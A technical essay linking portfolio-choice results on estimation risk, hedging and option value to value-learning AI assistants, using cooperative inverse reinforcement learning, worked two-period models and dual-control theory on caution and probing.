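Estimation risk is the extra variance that doubt about a parameter adds to a single-period investor's next return. Economists used the name before they studied long-horizon learning, and Xia (2000), in *Learning about Predictability*, traces it to work by Brown, Klein and Bawa on single-period investors. The risk vanishes in continuous time, as shown earlier, but over a long horizon it reappears through the term a²vT².

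*Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable* (Barberis, 2000) measured this effect with monthly data on American stocks from 1952 to 1995. The first investors it considers choose a portfolio, hold it for up to ten years and never update their beliefs. With R = 5, they put 69 percent in stocks at every horizon if they treat the estimated mean and variance as exact, but 58 percent at a ten-year horizon if they allow for uncertainty in the estimates. With data from 1986 to 1995 only, the gap grows to 35 percentage points. The formula for the best constant fraction reproduces all these figures once half the variance is added to the mean to convert logarithmic returns into ordinary ones.

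Barberis then lets the investors revise their estimate and their portfolio once a year. They too hold less at longer horizons. He notes that the results look alike but insists that the cause is "very different". Buy-and-hold investors, he argues, face a variance that grows faster than the horizon, while those who learn are hedging against changes in their own estimate. The equality derived above suggests that the cause is the same. With a normal prior and continuous trading, both kinds of investor start with the same position, for every horizon and every R at which an optimum exists, and differ only in what they do afterwards. Both arguments describe consequences of the same fact, that returns with a common unknown mean are correlated.

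### News that today's holding cannot hedge

Information about the future may be unrelated to today's return. Suppose the investor knows this year's mean return, but next year's depends on an election whose outcome is independent of this year's prices. No position in the stock this year then pays more under one winner than under the other. As explained earlier, because ψ is independent of this year's return, her future prospects drop out of today's choice if she has constant relative risk aversion. She chooses the myopic amount, however much the election matters to her. Gollier proves this for every such investor. For most other utility functions, this kind of news can still change the first position.

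This argument requires that she know the current mean. If μ is unknown and also governs this year's return, a high return and a favourable analyst's report on μ tend to occur together, even if the analyst's errors are purely random, because both depend on μ. This is why the investor who learns the truth at once does not choose the myopic position in the table.

When returns and news move together, the direction also matters. Barberis also studies a market in which the dividend yield, dividends divided by price, predicts returns. A rise in price lowers the yield, so it is bad news about future returns. In his data, the correlation between surprises in price and surprises in yield is about −0.94. An investor with R above 1 responds by holding more stock, because it pays off when her prospects get worse. Uncertainty about the mean return has the opposite effect, because it makes a high return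 good news about future returns.

### When better information does change the first choice

In other problems the prospect of better information changes what a person should do today, even though nothing she holds today is correlated with the news. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, analyse the consumption of a good that may turn out to be toxic. Society consumes c₁ now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of the early consumption remains in the environment, so the later exposure is C = δc₁ + c₂, and the damage is xC, where x is unknown. Before choosing c₂, society sees some evidence about x. It therefore maximises

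u(c₁) + E[max E v(c₂ − xC)],

where the inner expectation uses the evidence and the maximum is over c₂. The question is whether better evidence later should mean less consumption now. International treaties often appeal to a "precautionary principle", under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection, and the model provides a way to examine its economic basis.

The prospect of better evidence has two opposing effects on how much society consumes now. Society will be able to consume more of the good if it proves harmless and less if it proves harmful, so it expects to be better off later and has less reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect, and its strength depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. But better evidence also makes future exposure more variable, since exposure will depend on the evidence. This is a reason to build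 up a reserve by consuming less now, which they call the precautionary effect. Its strength depends on absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly a person saves in response to risk in her future income.

Better evidence lowers early consumption if P is greater than 2A and raises it if P is less than 2A. For power utility, A = R/W and P = (R + 1)/W, so P exceeds 2A exactly when R is below 1. Gollier and colleagues prove the rule for small risks, for damage with only two possible levels, and for the family of utility functions in which risk tolerance, 1/A, is a straight line in wealth with slope 1/γ. In that family, better evidence lowers early consumption exactly when γ is between 0 and 1. Exponential utility is the limit as γ goes to infinity, so better evidence raises early consumption in that case. For utility functions outside the family, they show that there are always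 some examples in which better evidence lowers early consumption and others in which it raises it.

The logarithmic case is again neutral, but the effect of R above 1 is reversed. In the portfolio problem, an investor with R above 1 takes less risk, whereas here the prospect of better evidence leads a society with R above 1 to consume more of the suspect good.

The two results have the same cause. Gollier and colleagues use the utility function (100 + c)^(1−γ)/(1−γ) in their numerical example. Let w = 100 − δc₁ be what remains after the lasting cost of early consumption. The best expected utility in the second period is then w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) times a factor ψ that depends on the evidence. Better evidence raises this utility on average, so the average of ψ must rise if γ is below 1 and fall if it is above 1. The value of an extra unit of w is proportional to ψ. When γ is below 1, better opportunities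 therefore make resources more valuable, so society saves more of them for later and the investor buys an asset that pays off when her opportunities are good.

In the numerical example, δ is 0.9 and the damage x is 0.8 or 1.15 with equal probability. The evidence, if there is any, shifts the probabilities to 70 and 30 percent in one direction or the other. The table gives the optimal early consumption, recomputed from these inputs. In the last column society cannot choose a negative c₂, which would mean removing some of the toxic stock. (In their text, the middle entry for γ = ½ is 4 instead of 2.3, which doesn't match the inputs.)

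| γ | No evidence | Evidence, stock removable | Evidence, stock not removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Gollier and colleagues note that econometric estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. If γ is above 1, as most economists believe, risk attitude alone does not support the precautionary principle in this model. The last column suggests a better argument for the principle.

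### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of information favours keeping options open when one option is irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using a piece of land that its owner can preserve or permanently develop in each of two periods.

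Suppose developing the land now brings 4 in the first period. In the second period, developed land will be worth either 20 more or 16 less than preserved land, with equal probability, so on average it is worth 2 more. Developing now has an expected value of 4 + 2 = 6. If the owner will learn nothing before the second period, waiting to develop is worth only 2, so she should develop now. If she will learn the true value by then, she should wait, because developing only in the good case has an expected value of ½ × 20 = 10.

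The information raises the value of waiting from 2 to 10. Fisher calls this difference of 8 the option value; others call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on risk aversion. In general, it is the expected value of the better choice minus the value of the choice that is better in expectation, E[max] − max[E], and it is never negative. As with the assistant that waits before deleting old mail, the calculation uses no utility function, so it applies to a risk-neutral owner too. Here waiting avoids a 50 percent chance of losing 16, which is worth 8, and gives up the 4 from the first period.

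The OECD explains that option value of this kind requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. If the owner could restore the land at no cost, she would develop now, collect the 4 and still have the choice later, for a total of 14. The investor in the portfolio problem can also undo her choice freely, so expecting information later gives her no reason to stay out of the market today.

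Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that better information reduces the first-period choice if the marginal value of that choice is a concave function of the beliefs held in the second period. Gollier and colleagues use this general condition in their proofs. Information spreads out the beliefs a person may come to hold, and spreading out the argument of a concave function lowers its average. In the land example, the gain from developing now instead of waiting is 4 + min(e, 0), where e is the expected advantage of developed land as the owner will see it in the second period. Without information, e is 2 and the gain is 4. With information, e is 20 or −16 and the average gain is −4.

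In the toxic-good example, irreversibility lowers early consumption for all three values of γ. At γ = 1 it accounts for the entire effect of the evidence, because attitude to risk does not push consumption either way. At γ = 2 it nearly cancels the increase that the evidence would otherwise cause. But irreversibility does not always favour protecting the environment. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on investment in pollution control, which society cannot quickly recover if the pollution turns out to be harmless. When the precaution itself is irreversible, the prospect of information is a reason to take less of it now.

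## How does the portfolio result translate to an agent unsure what a human wants?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game mentioned earlier, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can learn this way that she values coffee, but it should then bring her some, not start wanting coffee itself. The paper therefore gives the robot one fixed aim, to maximise the human's reward, and leaves it to learn what that reward is.

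The reward in each round depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a fixed reward parameter θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ. The players try to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward t rounds away is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

In their example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. A robot that sees two staples then believes θ is between 0 and one third, with a mean of one sixth. On average, 90 staples are then worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. The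 robot makes staples, just as it would if it knew θ was one sixth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that whenever the robot acts alone and expects no further evidence, which they call the deployment phase, its best policy is the one that would be best if the mean of its belief about θ were the truth. When evidence is still to come, they show only that the robot can choose its best action from the current state and its belief about θ alone. Finding the best policy then means solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that computing exact solutions is still infeasible in general. Acting on the mean is therefore a tempting shortcut even for a robot that is still learning.

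### Why the mean reward is enough when learning has stopped

The result for the deployment phase rests on a theorem that Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved in 2007. Fix a policy and count how often, on average, it takes the agent to each state, giving later visits less weight. The value of the policy is the sum over all states of this count times the reward in that state. If w is the list of counts and ρ the list of rewards, the value is w·ρ, which is linear in ρ. An agent that doesn't know ρ therefore expects

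E[w·ρ] = w·E[ρ],

and the policy that maximises the right-hand side is the best one for the mean reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the proof to continuous states, provided that total rewards are bounded.

We can take w out of the expectation only if the counts don't depend on the true rewards. They don't if the agent will learn nothing more, because it then behaves the same way whatever the true rewards are. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) accordingly states the result for a "static distribution" of θ. An agent that is still learning will later visit states more often if their true rewards are high, so w and ρ are correlated and the expectation no longer splits. The investor's problem fails to split for a similar reason when her returns are correlated with her future opportunities.

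"Acting on the best guess" can also mean several things, and the theorem supports only one of them, which is choosing the action with the highest mean reward. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its user would gain 1 from an unprompted reply and a 30 percent chance that she would lose 5. The most probable reward function favours sending the reply, but the mean reward is −0.8, so the assistant should not send it. Averaging the parameter θ can also go wrong. If a meeting is equally likely to be on Monday or Friday, the average day is Wednesday, when there is no meeting. The agent can use the mean of θ only if the reward is linear in θ, as it is with the paperclips.

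The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports an objection by Choi and Kim, who showed that using the mean reward can lead to a policy inconsistent with the behaviour of the person the agent learned from. For example, if θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the robot in the office should make 50 of each item, which is worth 50 for certain, because making 90 of one kind has an expected value of only 45. A human who knew whether her own θ was 0 or 1 would never make 50 of each. The objection matters if the robot's aim is to imitate her, but if its aim is to serve her, a compromise she would not choose for herself can be the best choice while the robot does not know θ.

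The theorem also explains why a simple way of training agents can work. A reward model trained to minimise squared error learns the mean reward given the evidence, so an agent that maximises the model's output also maximises expected reward. In one test in *Supervised Reward Inference*, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal after seeing only gestures towards that goal. It covered 82 percent of the distance on average, compared with 90 percent for an arm trained on the true reward. Its failures came mostly from gaps in the training data, which sometimes led the model to give behaviour undeservedly high scores. The theorem guarantees the best policy only for a given belief, so the agent can still act badly if its belief is wrong.

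Finally, the agent must care only about the expected total, or the mean reward no longer determines its choice. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites work in which the agent maximises conditional value-at-risk, the average result over some worst fraction of cases. Suppose the office robot believes that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, with all values equally likely. The mean is 0.4, and 90 staples have an expected value of 54. In the worst tenth of cases they are worth only about 38 on average, so a robot that maximises its average over those cases makes 50 of each instead.

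### Matching the two problems

The table matches the parts of the investor's problem with those of the assistant's, and notes where each match is loose.

| Investor | Value-learning agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the stock | Benefit to the human from one unit of action | The agent may never see it |
| Unknown mean μ | Reward parameter θ | A person may have no settled preference |
| Price history | The human's choices, corrections and ratings | The human may choose them in order to teach |
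| Noise in returns | Errors in the feedback | They affect what the agent learns, not what the human gains |
| Amount in the stock | Scale of the action | Doing more may have its own cost |
| Wealth | Total reward, or resources | Rewards add up; resources may compound |
| Horizon | Time during which the agent acts under the same θ | The user may change her mind sooner |
| Risk aversion | Curvature of the agent's utility over its total | Designers or training determine it |

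A stock return both pays the investor and informs her. For the assistant, the benefit and the information have separate sources. The user benefits from the assistant's action, and the assistant learns from whatever the user says or does. Hedging is still possible because the benefit and the feedback both depend on θ. If θ is high, a large action was good for the user, and the feedback will probably be favourable too.

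Human feedback also differs from prices in that a cooperative human may give up some reward to inform the robot, whereas prices aren't set to teach the investor. In the office example, suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot assumes that the human makes what she likes best. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each item is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that behaving like an expert who works alone is not always the best way to teach.

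A robot that overlooks this possibility may learn too little. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a block-building task with two possible target shapes. One human move is the only good move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot gives the first shape a probability b and assumes that the human ignores the robot, seeing this move raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of one quarter rises only to 0.4, so the robot builds the second shape whatever the human does, even if she is perfectly rational and wants the first.

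There may also be no single θ to find. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who can't compare two options but has to pick one. She may pick differently the next time, and an agent that assumes complete preferences will attribute the reversal to error. Further observations would then make the agent more confident about a value of θ that doesn't exist. The models below assume that θ exists and is constant.

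### Two periods of passive learning

No published source appears to work out the following model, so every step is shown. In each of two periods the agent chooses the scale of its action, a₁ and then a₂. The payoff to the human in period t is

aₜθ − ½caₜ².

Here θ is her benefit from each unit of action, and c is a positive number that makes each further unit a greater burden on her than the last. If the action is sending unprompted replies, the burden might be the time she spends reading them. The agent's belief about θ is normal with mean m and variance v. Between the periods, it receives feedback x, equal to θ plus independent normal noise, whatever a₁ was. The agent doesn't see the payoffs. It has exponential utility with parameter β over the total payoff G, so it values a normally distributed G at its mean minus β/2 times its variance.

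If there were only one period, the agent would maximise am − ½ca² − ½βa²v. The derivative is zero at

a = m/(c + βv),

which is the myopic policy. With two periods, start from the end. Once the feedback has arrived, the belief has mean m₁ and variance v₁. The agent has already taken its first action but still doesn't know what it was worth, so the uncertain part of its total is (a₁ + a₂)θ. It chooses a₂ to maximise

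(a₁ + a₂)m₁ − ½c(a₁² + a₂²) − ½β(a₁ + a₂)²v₁,

which gives

a₂ = (m₁ − βv₁a₁)/(c + βv₁).

Inserting this and collecting terms leaves a value of

(m₁ + ca₁)²/[2(c + βv₁)] − ca₁².

Before the feedback arrives, m₁ is itself uncertain. From the agent's point of view it is normal with mean m and variance v − v₁, the part of the original uncertainty that the feedback will remove. The next step uses a standard property of exponential utility. If X is normal with mean M and variance w, the agent values X²/(2D) at M²/[2(D + βw)] plus a term that doesn't depend on M. Here X is m₁ + ca₁, D is c + βv₁ and w is v − v₁. Therefore

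D + βw = c + βv₁ + β(v − v₁) = c + βv,

and v₁ cancels. What remains for the agent to maximise is

(m + ca₁)²/[2(c + βv)] − ca₁².

Setting the derivative to zero gives c(m + ca₁)/(c + βv) = 2ca₁, and so

a₁ = m/(c + 2βv).

The first action is the same whether the feedback will reveal θ exactly, give a faint hint of it or contain no information. In the last case, the agent takes the action m/(c + 2βv) twice. The investor with a normal prior behaves the same way. Both do so because one unknown governs every period, so an error about it is repeated.

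The feedback is still valuable. Its value is the term left out above, (1/2β)·log[(c + βv)/(c + βv₁)], which grows as v₁ falls. When m, v, c and β all equal 1, feedback that reveals θ is worth 0.35. But this value doesn't depend on a₁, so it gives the agent no reason to change its first action.

The table gives the first action for m = v = c = 1. With T periods, the 2 in the formula becomes T, which follows from repeating the same argument for each additional period.

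| β | Treats m as certain | One period | Two periods | Ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | no optimum |

At β = 1, the risk within the present period halves the action. The myopic policy includes that reduction, so the departure from myopia is the further fall from 0.50 to 0.33. The risk-seeking agent in the last row takes a larger action than its myopic policy would. Over ten periods it has no best action, because c + Tβv is negative, which makes a larger action always better. This is the additive counterpart of the nirvana strategies in the portfolio problem.

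The second action does depend on the precision of the feedback. Suppose β = 1, the noise in the feedback has variance 1, and the feedback leaves the mean of the agent's belief at 1. The variance of the belief falls to 0.5, and the agent raises its action from 0.33 to 0.56. With the same belief but no first action, it would have chosen 0.67. It chooses the lower action because the value of the first action is still unknown and depends on the same θ.

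### Why risk neutrality takes the place of logarithmic utility

When β is zero, the first action is m/c regardless of the number of periods or how uncertain the agent is. *The Role of Learning in Dynamic Portfolio Decisions* puts the dividing line for investors at logarithmic utility. When rewards add up, the dividing line is risk neutrality, so a risk-averse agent does less than its myopic policy would, and a risk-seeking agent does more.

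The two lines both follow from the agent maximising an expected sum in which today's choice affects only today's term. An investor's wealth is multiplied by a growth factor every period, so the logarithm of her wealth is a sum with one term per period. Logarithmic utility makes her indifferent to risk in that sum. The assistant's total reward is already a sum, so the assistant must be indifferent to risk in the reward itself.

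Logarithmic utility therefore doesn't make an agent myopic if its rewards are additive. The agent's absolute risk aversion is one divided by the reward it has already accumulated, so with 10 units it behaves roughly like an agent with β = 0.1. In the table, that agent chooses 0.83, while the myopic policy is 0.91.

The investor's and the assistant's problems have similar solutions. By Longo and Mainini's result, an investor with exponential utility and a safe return of zero starts with m/(βσ² + βvT) dollars in the stock. The assistant's first action is m/(c + βvT), which differs only in that c replaces βσ². The investor limits her position because she dislikes the noise in returns, so β multiplies both terms in her denominator. The assistant has a reason to limit its action even if it doesn't mind risk, because as β shrinks, the reduction due to the unknown θ disappears but c, the cost of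 doing more, remains.

### A risk-neutral agent whose resources compound

Risk neutrality does not lead to myopia if what the agent earns today determines how much it can do tomorrow. Suppose an agent manages a computing budget and can put any share of it into a project. If the project suits the user, the amount invested doubles. Otherwise, only 40 percent of it is left. The agent thinks the project suits her with probability 0.35, and will learn whether it does after the first period, even if it invests nothing. It wants to maximize its expected budget after two periods.

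Over one period, each unit in the project becomes 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.96 units on average, so the myopic agent stays out. Over two periods, an agent that stays out at first and invests in the second period only if the project turns out to be good ends with an average of 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.35 units per starting unit. If it invests everything in the first period and continues only if the project is good, it ends with 0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 1.66. It should therefore accept an expected loss in the first period. Investing early gives it more to invest later if the project is good, but no extra information. If the project instead added 1 or −0.6 to a running total in each period, without changing how much the agent could do later, the agent would stay out at first.

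The general rule comes from the investor's problem with R set to zero. The agent's best attainable expected wealth is then W·u(m, t), where u is the expected growth factor of each unit of wealth until the horizon. The expression it maximises reduces to

a[(m − r) + v·uₘ/u],

where uₘ is the derivative of u with respect to m. This is a straight line in a, so without a limit on its position the agent would borrow as much as it could. If a must lie between 0 and 1, it invests everything when the bracket is positive and nothing when it is negative. The myopic agent invests only if m is above r. Since u rises with m, the second term is positive, and the forward-looking agent also invests when m is slightly below r.

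The expected return at which the agent starts to invest can be only so far below the safe rate. Raising the mean return by one percentage point for T years can multiply final wealth by at most e^(0.01T), so uₘ/u is never larger than T. With the longer record from Brennan's example, v is 0.0243², and over 20 years vT is 0.012. The agent might therefore start to invest when it expects a return slightly below the safe rate, but never when it expects one more than 1.2 percentage points below it.

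### When the myopic policy is exactly right

For an agent whose rewards add up, three conditions together are enough for the myopic policy to be optimal at every step:

- it is risk-neutral in its total reward;
- the evidence it will see doesn't depend on what it does;
- its actions don't change what it can do later, or what that will be worth.

The first condition means that the agent maximises a sum of expected rewards. The other two mean that changing today's action does not change any later term. The best action today is therefore the one with the highest expected reward today, given the evidence so far. This holds for any belief, whether or not it is normally distributed, and for any discount factor.

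The agent has a reason to hedge if the first condition fails, to probe if the second fails, and to wait before doing something irreversible if the third fails. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since an investor with logarithmic utility is also myopic even though her wealth compounds.

The third condition is strict, because even crossing a room changes what a robot can do next. This doesn't contradict the theorem about the deployment phase, in which the robot may plan many steps ahead and take irreversible actions. In that phase, the robot treats its belief as final but takes full account of how its actions change the world. Irreversible actions become a problem for planning on the mean reward only when the robot will receive more evidence.

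Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a shortcut that makes the opposite assumption, that both players will know the goal from the next step on. Under this assumption, their robot chooses the action with the highest expected value given its current belief. They identify a class of games in which this is exactly optimal, because the human's first action reveals the goal. In the passive model above, assuming that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step leads to the same first action as assuming that none of it will. The two assumptions lead to different actions in the example of the user's old mail, where deletion is irreversible.

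### What an AI's wealth might be

Which of these results applies to an AI depends on which quantity corresponds to wealth. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, that quantity is a discounted sum of rewards, and the players maximise its expected value. The standard model therefore already meets the first condition, and a robot in it has no reason to hedge.

An AI may also control something that compounds, such as money, computing time, or the trust of a user who hands over a larger share of her inbox after every good month. An agent that maximises its expected final stock of such things will take more risk than its myopic policy recommends. It is doubtful that its objective should include them at all, since they matter to the user only for what the agent does with them.

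The user's own attitude to risk is separate and belongs in the reward function. Suppose an assistant manages her savings, which compound, and its reward is her utility from her final wealth. If her relative risk aversion is 3, an assistant that is risk-neutral in this reward will hold exactly the same portfolio as the R = 3 investor, including the hedging demand. The third condition fails here because today's gains change what later investments are worth. A positive β would add to her caution about wealth the assistant's own caution about how well it is serving her.

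β is hard to set because rewards have no natural unit. If designers multiply all rewards by ten, a risk-neutral agent behaves as before, but a risk-averse one becomes more cautious unless they also divide β by ten. Relative risk aversion avoids this problem but needs a natural zero, which reward functions usually lack, unlike wealth. Adding 100 to the total reward greatly changes the behavior of an agent with logarithmic utility, though it doesn't affect one with exponential utility.

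The investor also knows how rich she is, whereas an assistant may not know how well it has done so far. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, both players receive the reward, but the robot's policy depends only on the states and actions it has seen, so it can't react to the reward it earned. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants in a building game, the assistant can't see θ or the rewards that depend on it either. An agent with constant relative risk aversion would then have to estimate its own wealth before deciding how much risk to take, and that estimate would change with its belief about θ.

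Other models let the assistant see its reward. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human and the assistant both receive the reward after every round. Seeing the reward would violate the second condition in the two-period model. An agent that saw a payoff of a₁θ − ½ca₁² could work out θ exactly, unless a₁ was zero, because the payoff would then be zero for every θ. If the payoff were noisy, a larger action would give clearer evidence about θ, and even a risk-neutral agent could have a reason to choose an action other than m/c.

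## What changes when the agent's own actions decide what it learns?

The portfolio results assume that the investor sees the same prices whatever she holds, so she can choose a position without considering how it will affect what she learns. By contrast, an email assistant that does nothing may never learn anything about θ.

Economists make the same distinction for firms. Koulovatianos, Mirman and Santugini (2011), in *Investment in a Monopoly with Bayesian Learning*, call learning active if a firm's decisions affect the information it learns from, and passive if they don't. A firm in perfect competition can't influence demand, so it can only learn passively. A monopolist may learn either way, depending on what it doesn't know. If it knows the demand curve but not the average size of the random shocks to demand, it can work out each shock from the price, whatever quantity it sold. If it doesn't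 know the slope of the curve, the quantity it sells affects how much it can learn about the slope from the price. Similarly, an assistant can learn whether its user prefers short emails by reading what she writes, but it probably has to send some unprompted replies to find out how she likes them.

### Caution and probing

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied this problem in 1960. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) credits him with the term "dual control" for the trade-off between controlling a system well now and acting to learn about it. *Caution and probing in stochastic control* (Jacobs and Patchell, 1972) concluded that the best control law may need two extra terms, one for caution and one for probing.

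Caution arises when an engineer doesn't know how strongly a system responds to her input. If an input u moves the system by bu, the effect of an error in her estimate of b grows in proportion to u, so the expected squared error includes u² times the variance of b. She therefore uses a smaller input when b is more uncertain, even though she only minimises expected cost. She would do the same in the last period, when there is nothing left to learn, so this caution is not a hedging demand. It resembles the effect of βv in the one-period policy m/(c + βv).

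Unlike caution, probing usually favors a larger input, because a larger input reveals more about b. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated both effects in a two-period problem with an unknown b. In their first case, treating the estimate of b as certain gives a first input of 2.53. Caution outweighed probing, so the best first input was smaller, at 1.63. They found it by averaging 10,000 simulated runs for each candidate, and its average loss was about 5 percent lower than with 2.53.

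In another case the estimate of b was zero, which implies that the input has no effect. A controller that acts on this estimate does nothing, so it learns nothing about b. Three more elaborate methods also chose an input of zero. The best first input was 1.67, which reduced the expected cost from 24.1 to 17.6. Bar-Shalom and Tse write that caution dominates in all their other cases, but their results include a second exception, in which the state after the first period carried no cost. The best first input was then 0.85, compared with 0.34 for a controller that treated its estimate as exact.

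An agent that is cautious and doesn't probe can stay uncertain, and therefore stay cautious. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that a cautious controller reduces its input as uncertainty rises, which "can entirely prevent learning".

### When acting on the estimate is still optimal

Control theorists say certainty equivalence holds when the best policy has the same form as it would without uncertainty, with the estimate in place of the unknown. The best-known conditions for it come from Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*. They studied systems whose state responds linearly to the controls, with a quadratic cost and sensors of any kind. They proved that certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the controls have no dual effect, meaning that past controls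 don't affect the variance of the estimation error.

The "if" half fits the earlier result that a risk-neutral agent with passive evidence can act on m. The "only if" half is wrong. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in the proof and constructed a counterexample. In it, the state starts at an unknown value with mean zero, and the sensor shows nothing in the first period and only the state's sign in the second. The certainty-equivalent first input is zero. Pushing the state in either direction would make its sign easier to predict, and so less informative. Zero is therefore the best input for both control and learning, even though the input affects what the controller learns.

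An agent may also have no use for what it learns. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study an agent that observes its input times θ, plus noise. Let J(m, v) be its expected future cost when its belief about θ has mean m and variance v. Evidence that removes an amount η of the variance also moves the mean by a random amount with variance η. Under mild conditions, they prove that these two changes cancel on average for every belief and every η exactly when

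∂J/∂v = ½ ∂²J/∂m².

This is the heat equation, and each of its solutions is the average of some function of θ alone, taken over the agent's belief. Future loss then depends on θ but not on what the agent knows about it. For example, if designers have already fixed what an assistant will do next month, feedback can't improve next month's work. The assistant should do what looks best today, even though its action will change its belief.

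Their simplest example is J = m² + λv. When λ = 1, J is the expected value of θ², which evidence can't change on average, so the agent acts on m. When λ is above 1, the agent chooses larger inputs in order to learn, and when λ is below 1, it chooses smaller ones. A λ below 1 can't come from an agent that will make the best use of its evidence, because free information never raises such an agent's expected cost, but it could come from a poor approximation of future costs.

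### Two periods of active learning

The two-period model of the assistant needs only one change. The payoff in each period is still aθ − ½ca², but the feedback after the first period is now

y = aθ + noise,

where a is the first action and the noise has variance s². If a is the number of unprompted replies, y might be the change in the user's overall rating of the assistant, which other events also affect. Dividing y by a gives an estimate of θ with noise variance s²/a², so a larger action gives clearer evidence. By the updating rule for normal beliefs, the variance after the feedback is

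p(a) = 1/(1/v + a²/s²).

The agent has a reason to do more because the noise stays the same size as a grows. If the noise also grew in proportion to a, dividing by a would give equally good evidence for every action except zero, and learning would be almost passive.

The second-period choice is the same as before, with p(a) in place of v₁, so the value after the feedback is

(m₁ + ca)²/[2(c + βp(a))] − ca².

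Before the feedback, m₁ is normal with mean m and variance v − p(a). Applying the same property of exponential utility as in the passive model, and keeping the term that was constant there, gives

(m + ca)²/[2(c + βv)] − ca² + (1/2β)·log[(c + βv)/(c + βp(a))].

The logarithm is the value of the feedback. In the passive model it didn't depend on the first action, but now it does. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

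c(m + ca)/(c + βv) − 2ca − p′(a)/[2(c + βp(a))] = 0.

The first two terms alone give the passive answer, m/(c + 2βv). Since p′(a) = −2a·p(a)²/s², the last term, the probing term, equals a·p(a)²/[s²(c + βp(a))]. It has the same sign as a, so it pushes the action away from zero.

The table gives the first action when m, v, c and s² all equal 1.

| β | Myopic | Passive evidence | Active evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
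| −0.2 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The change from the second column to the third is the hedging demand, and the change from the third to the fourth is the effect of probing. Both give the risk-seeking agent a reason to do more than its myopic policy recommends, while the risk-neutral agent's only reason is probing. By choosing 1.20, the risk-neutral agent gives up 0.02 of expected payoff in the first period and gains about 0.045 in the second.

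For a risk-averse agent, hedging and probing work against each other. Probing offsets about two thirds of the reduction from hedging at β = 1, and more than all of it at β = 0.1. At β of about 0.56 the two effects cancel, and the agent takes exactly its myopic action. An observer might conclude that this agent never looks ahead, even though it is both hedging and probing.

### Why probing is not a hedging demand

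Unlike hedging, probing doesn't require a curved utility function, as the row for β = 0 shows. The agent probes because today's action affects the quality of the evidence it will get. If the same feedback will arrive whatever the agent does, p(a) is constant, so p′(a) is zero and probing disappears. The passive formula then applies again, and the hedging demand is unchanged.

Probing is also weak when the noise is very small or very large. With the other parameters at 1 and β = 0, the first action is 1.07 when the noise variance is 0.1, 1.20 when it is 1 and 1.09 when it is 10. With little noise, the action that is best for today already reveals most of what the agent could learn, and with a lot of noise, a somewhat larger action reveals little more.

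The two effects depend on the estimate in opposite ways. In the passive model the hedging demand is proportional to m, so an agent with an estimate of zero has no hedging demand, but it can still have a strong reason to probe. Suppose m = 0, v = 4, c = s² = 1 and β = 0, and the agent can take negative actions, such as making replies shorter instead of longer. The myopic agent does nothing, so it learns nothing and its estimate stays at zero. The best first action is 0.87 in either direction, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.375 in the first period and raises it by 1.5 in the second. In general, a risk-neutral agent with an estimate of zero should probe if v is greater than sc, and its best action reduces the variance to exactly sc.

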